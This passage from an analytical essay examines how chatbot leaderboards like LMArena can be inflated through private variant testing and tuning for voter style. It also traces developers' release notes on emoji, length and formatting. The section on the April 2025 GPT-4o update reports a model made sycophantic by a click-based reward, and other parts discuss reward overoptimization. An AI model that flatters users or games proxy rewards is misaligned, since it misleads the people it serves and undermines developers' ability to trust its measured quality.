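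A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. LMArena adds that this bias disappears as new votes arrive after release, because the luck that raised the variant's score doesn't affect the new votes.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted one version of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, under two names, then submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B under separate names.

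| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | 1,052 | 1,069 | 4 |
| Different versions | 1,059 | 1,097 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the identical versions had overlapping confidence intervals, which extended about 20 points on either side of each score. A 17-point difference is ordinary for scores with that much uncertainty. But someone who saw only the higher score would have ranked the model above four competing models that scored higher than the other version. The 38-point difference in the second test is about twice its standard error, so those two versions probably differed in how much voters liked them.

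The larger disagreement is over whether such real differences count as inflation. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for the preferences of millions of people.

That argument works only if voters prefer variants for their quality. Suppose the scores of 20 variants vary independently with quality, the appeal of their style, and luck, with standard deviations of 10, 24 and 6 points. The combined standard deviation is about 27 points, so the top-scoring variant is expected to score 50 points above average. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance, so about 7 of those points come from quality, 40 from style and 3 from luck. New votes would remove the 3 points from luck but not the 40 from style. Picking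 the top scorer is best-of-n selection against a proxy reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but with whole models in place of single answers.

Luck can explain little of the gap between the two Mavericks. At the time, LMArena published scores for such models after 2,000 votes. With that many votes, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 16 points too high by chance, but the gap was 130 points. The versions must have differed in some way that voters could see.

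### Learning the site's prompts

A developer can also do well on Chatbot Arena by learning what its users ask. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word, and 9% appeared again in the same or very similar wording.

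The site's prompts are also unusual. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A developer with more models on the site receives more of these prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

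To measure the value of training on Arena data, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, varying only the share of examples taken from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
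| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence of overfitting to the Arena. MMLU is a narrow check on that claim, because a model could get better at open-ended requests without learning new facts.

LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, so the result doesn't show how models would score on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.986 between Arena-Hard and Arena rankings, but Feuer and colleagues found only 0.81 across eight models. Even a high correlation among existing models might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

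The experiment also can't separate the effect of Arena's prompts from the effect of the answers' style. Arena battles contain both prompts and answers, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how well-liked chatbots write. Fine-tuning on the same prompts paired with plain, brief answers would show how much of the gain came from the prompts.

The Maverick scores have the same ambiguity. Meta may have used Arena prompts to train the experimental version, and we couldn't tell from its score. But memorizing repeated prompts would not have been enough to explain the scores. If 9% of prompts were familiar and a model won all of those instead of half, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 54.5%, a gain of about 31 points on Arena's rating scale. Training on the general kinds of questions Arena users ask could add more.

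Tuning for style has the most direct support, because the published answers differ consistently in length, formatting and tone, and LMArena described the model as customized for human preference. The gap therefore shows that a developer could gain a great deal on Chatbot Arena by tuning a model for its voters, and that the style control used in April 2025 removed only part of that gain. It doesn't show how Meta did the tuning, since preference training, selection among the 27 variants or a different system prompt could each have produced answers like these.

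### Private testing under the current rules

Singh and colleagues said that an unstated policy favoured a few large companies, and they found no academic laboratory testing private models. LMArena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Even under the same rules, a small laboratory may submit fewer variants than a large company, since it may not have 27 to submit or know that it can.

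The researchers asked LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena chose milder changes. It promised to state publicly that all developers may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would also mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. In May 2025, it also made style control the default view of the leaderboard, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). That reduced the reward for length and markdown but not for tone.

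The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, would stop a repeat of the Maverick announcement in its original form:

- The leaderboard lists only models that are available to the public, or that will be within two weeks.
- A developer using the two-week route must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.
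- Any score based on votes from before release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tested.

Developers may still test many anonymous variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they don't want to release. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. A developer may also choose its public model's system prompt on the site, so the model's answers there can differ in style from its answers elsewhere. The rules thus mainly address lucky scores and mislabelled models, and they allow a company to tune a model for voters if it releases that same model to everyone.

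Besides testing privately, developers can benefit from luck by publicly submitting several near-identical models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that each copy gives the developer another chance at a high rank, even if every voter follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This matters because scores at the top of the leaderboard are close. When they wrote, the first-ranked model would have beaten the 20th in only 58% of votes, a lead of about 56 points. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) likewise argues that Bradley–Terry leaderboards can be manipulated even when their operators are impartial.

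Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, the models involved would all receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy could no longer outrank the others by chance. In their simulations, this made the ranking more accurate even when developers misjudged their own models. But they define quality as whatever voters prefer, so a developer whose most flattering variant wins the most votes could truthfully rank it first, and it would keep its score.

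## What developers have said and changed

On 27 March 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4o in a short post, promising better handling of detailed instructions, stronger coding, more creativity and "Fewer emojis". Willison (2025) reproduced the post in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* and was frustrated that a single tweet had to serve as release notes.

Developers explain little in their public statements. They could settle questions that the answers of released models leave open, because they know which rewards they used and can compare every version of a model. An announcement that a model now uses fewer lists is good evidence that the company wanted this, but weaker evidence that answers changed, because companies seldom publish counts. Companies also rarely explain what caused the lists.

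### More emoji, then fewer

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 29 January 2025 list "Increased emoji usage" among GPT-4o's improvements. OpenAI said the change was perhaps most noticeable when users typed emoji themselves, and asked for feedback. Eight weeks later, the March entry describes a slightly more concise version with fewer emoji and fewer "markdown hierarchies", presumably nested headings and lists. OpenAI said this made answers easier to read and less cluttered.

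If the model behaved as described, OpenAI could reduce its emoji use within weeks, without a new generation of models. The company had also come to think that fewer emoji were better. OpenAI didn't explain in either entry why emoji had increased. A reward model may have favoured them, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. OpenAI also first trains its models to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models, and those answers may have contained more emoji. Or someone may have decided that ChatGPT should seem livelier. OpenAI announced the increase as an improvement, which fits a deliberate choice best, but the company could also have noticed a side effect and presented it positively.

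The March version of GPT-4o ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind only Gemini 2.5, as Willison noted at the time. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick, with its long answers and frequent emoji, reached the same rank the following month. A model evidently didn't need that style to rank high. However, the March update also changed GPT-4o's coding and instruction-following, so its rank can't show whether the plainer style won or lost votes.

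An older entry better illustrates how a style can spread without anyone choosing it. In August 2024, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that ChatGPT users tended to prefer in its experiments, but said it couldn't specify exactly how the answers differed. It wrote that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. It kept adding good data, removing bad data and trying new methods, guided by user feedback and offline tests.

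A developer who selects models this way rewards whatever users liked, including length or layout, even if no one has noticed it. The entry is therefore fairly strong evidence that the conditions for overoptimization existed at OpenAI. It isn't evidence that overoptimization occurred, because users may have preferred the update for its content, and OpenAI didn't say the answers had grown longer.

### A fault that preference tests missed

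The clearest case of a developer tracing an unwanted behaviour to training signals is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. OpenAI blamed this partly on a new reward based on users' clicks. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, judging by their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the user data and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

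OpenAI could inspect the rewards, so its account is much better evidence of cause than anything outsiders can infer from the model's outputs. However, the account is an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI suspected that changes that had looked beneficial individually were harmful in combination.

The GPT-4o flattery episode is evidence about length and formatting only by analogy. If clicks can reward an agreeable answer, they can also reward a long and tidy one. But reviewers can immediately see that an answer is too long, while they may need several conversations to notice flattery. OpenAI reduced emoji and markdown in March, but the update it released a month later was far more flattering. Someone checking only the formatting would have thought GPT-4o was improving shortly before that update.

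The episode also shows that release notes can be incomplete. OpenAI described the April update as making "subtle changes" that left the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but later conceded that its notes had contained too little information. Answers may therefore have changed in length even when a company's release notes don't mention it.

Written standards have a similar weakness. In September 2025, OpenAI expanded the section on appropriate style in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out. A rule against padding would likewise show what a developer wants without showing what its rewards encourage.

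### Repeated trimming in 2026

In its announcements in the first half of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly discussed answers that included too much. Most of the entries below come from its release notes. The entry on the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant comes from 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant update to make ChatGPT smarter with fewer emoji*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
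| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | Puts the most important information first more reliably |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as closing lines that begin "If you want…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter answers with fewer "gratuitous emojis" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer answers that are too long or full of bullet points |

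OpenAI meant GPT-5.5 Instant to be concise from the start, but 23 days later it was cutting the model's long, bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI would have no reason to keep correcting wordy answers if it wanted them, so the repeated corrections are modest evidence that wordiness keeps returning as a by-product of training. It is also possible that users have become less patient, as Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, or that OpenAI keeps announcing "more concise" answers because they are easy to promise.

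The corrections came partly from user feedback. OpenAI said that the 3 March update directly reflected users' comments on tone, relevance and flow, problems that don't always show up in benchmarks. User feedback can evidently make answers shorter as well as longer, and which it does may depend on what the company asks. Someone choosing between two answers might prefer the fuller one but still complain after a month of reading answers like it.

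### One question answered at two lengths

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the most detailed first-hand example. It announced more direct answers, tighter formatting and less unhelpful detail, and showed how two models answered a cyclist in San Francisco who wanted to ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. The cyclist then added that they would leave at 5:30.

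| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Words in first answer, approximately | 177 | 70 |
| Bullet points in first answer | 3 | 0 |
| Words in second answer, approximately | 166 | 50 |
| Bullet points in second answer | 6 | 0 |

OpenAI said Sol's answer was stronger because it addressed the real question first, identified wind as the main issue and kept only the details the rider needed. Much of the older model's text looks like padding. Its second answer goes through the rain, temperature and wind again, although the departure time had hardly changed the forecast.

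The comparison is less one-sided than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5.5 Instant also answered the question immediately, with "Probably yes". Sol's first answer included a weather widget, which may have shown some of the detail that the text left out. About 20 of the answer's 70 words offered to watch the forecast and send an alert. Sol also omitted a warning about high surf and rip currents, which a cyclist asking about rain would need only if they planned to swim.

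The example shows exactly what OpenAI had come to consider excessive, but not how much shorter the average answer became, because OpenAI chose and judged the example itself and reported no reader votes.

The announcement also reported that, in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, Sol gave answers with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. This drop may reflect Sol's shorter answers rather than more accurate statements, because an answer that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to contain an error.

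Suppose each statement has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n statements contains an error is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ

By this calculation, cutting an answer from 30 statements to 12 would roughly halve the share of faulty answers, from 45% to 22%, without making any single statement more reliable. OpenAI credits the improvement to better use of sources, which may well be right. An error rate per statement would show how much of the improvement came from shorter answers.

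### Clearer writing in the autumn releases

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had brought the improved communication style of GPT-6 Astra, its largest model, to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), the company expected more clarity and fewer low-value details. That wording comes close to a definition of padding, so it is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted to remove padding, but it is a forecast and therefore weak evidence of what the models do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists "Collaboration style" among the improvements, alongside coding and factuality, so the company now advertises its models' manner.

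Anthropic made similar but vaguer statements that month. It says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) that Sonnet 5.5, like Opus 5.5, writes more clearly than its previous generation of models. Oberoi reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026) that Anthropic described communication as a concern for users of Opus 5. These statements show that Anthropic saw a fault in its older models' writing, but they don't identify the fault as length. Writing can be unclear because it is padded or because it is so compressed that readers have to reconstruct the missing steps.

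Cost gives developers another reason to shorten output, even if their reward models have no bias towards length. Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5 at the same price per token, because it typically needs far fewer tokens. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. These savings may come largely from hidden reasoning and tool use, so they are weak evidence about the length of the answers people read.

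### Settings, system prompts and new formats

Some style changes involve no training. In January 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. By then, ChatGPT users could also adjust its warmth and emoji use in settings, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect any single style to suit everyone. A shift that follows a system prompt edit can't count as evidence of reward overoptimization, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from the effects of retraining if the company hadn't announced the edit.

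On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its Standard and Light levels, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It unintentionally reduced it at the Extended level as well, and didn't restore that level until 4 February. Anyone who measured the model at the Extended level between those dates could have mistaken a configuration error for a deliberate change.

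A model's style can also depend on where people use it. OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for focused answers but made it available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, while Work and Codex kept the earlier version. Benchmark results from anywhere else would not have reflected the change.

ChatGPT's formatting grew richer again in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a feature called Intelligent UI lets GPT-6 combine text with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and interactive tools such as calculators and bill splitters. The model can choose the format automatically and can still answer in plain text. This was plainly a product decision, and it came only two months after OpenAI had promised less unnecessary formatting. Counts of headers, bold text and lists would miss most of this change, so an answer with an interactive calculator could register as less formatted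 than the bulleted answer it replaced.

### Cold answers and missing detail

Users have also objected when a model seemed too restrained. Weeks after GPT-5 came out in 2025, Altman acknowledged complaints that it felt "colder" and less helpful than its predecessor, and said that OpenAI had made its tone warmer, according to a CNBC report cited in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*. The complaints were more about manner than length, although GPT-5 had also written less excess text than GPT-4o on YapBench. OpenAI continued to adjust the tone of later models, making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026 and "more measured and grounded" on 10 February.

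OpenAI has also advertised fuller answers. In November 2024, it said a GPT-4o update gave more thorough responses about uploaded files. In June 2025, it reported that expert reviewers had rated o3-pro, a model for difficult problems, above o3 for clarity and comprehensiveness. Even the August 2026 announcement promised fuller responses for planning, research and writing. A developer that shortens quick answers and lengthens complex ones is neither merely following a reward for length nor treating all long answers as a fault.

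In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its small reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI had intended the version to improve response length, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, presumably markers of possible policy violations. The company didn't say whether answers had become longer or shorter, or whether the change in length had caused the flags. The case fits Lamparth and colleagues' finding that correcting for length can create a different fault, though the flags could equally have come from something else in the update.
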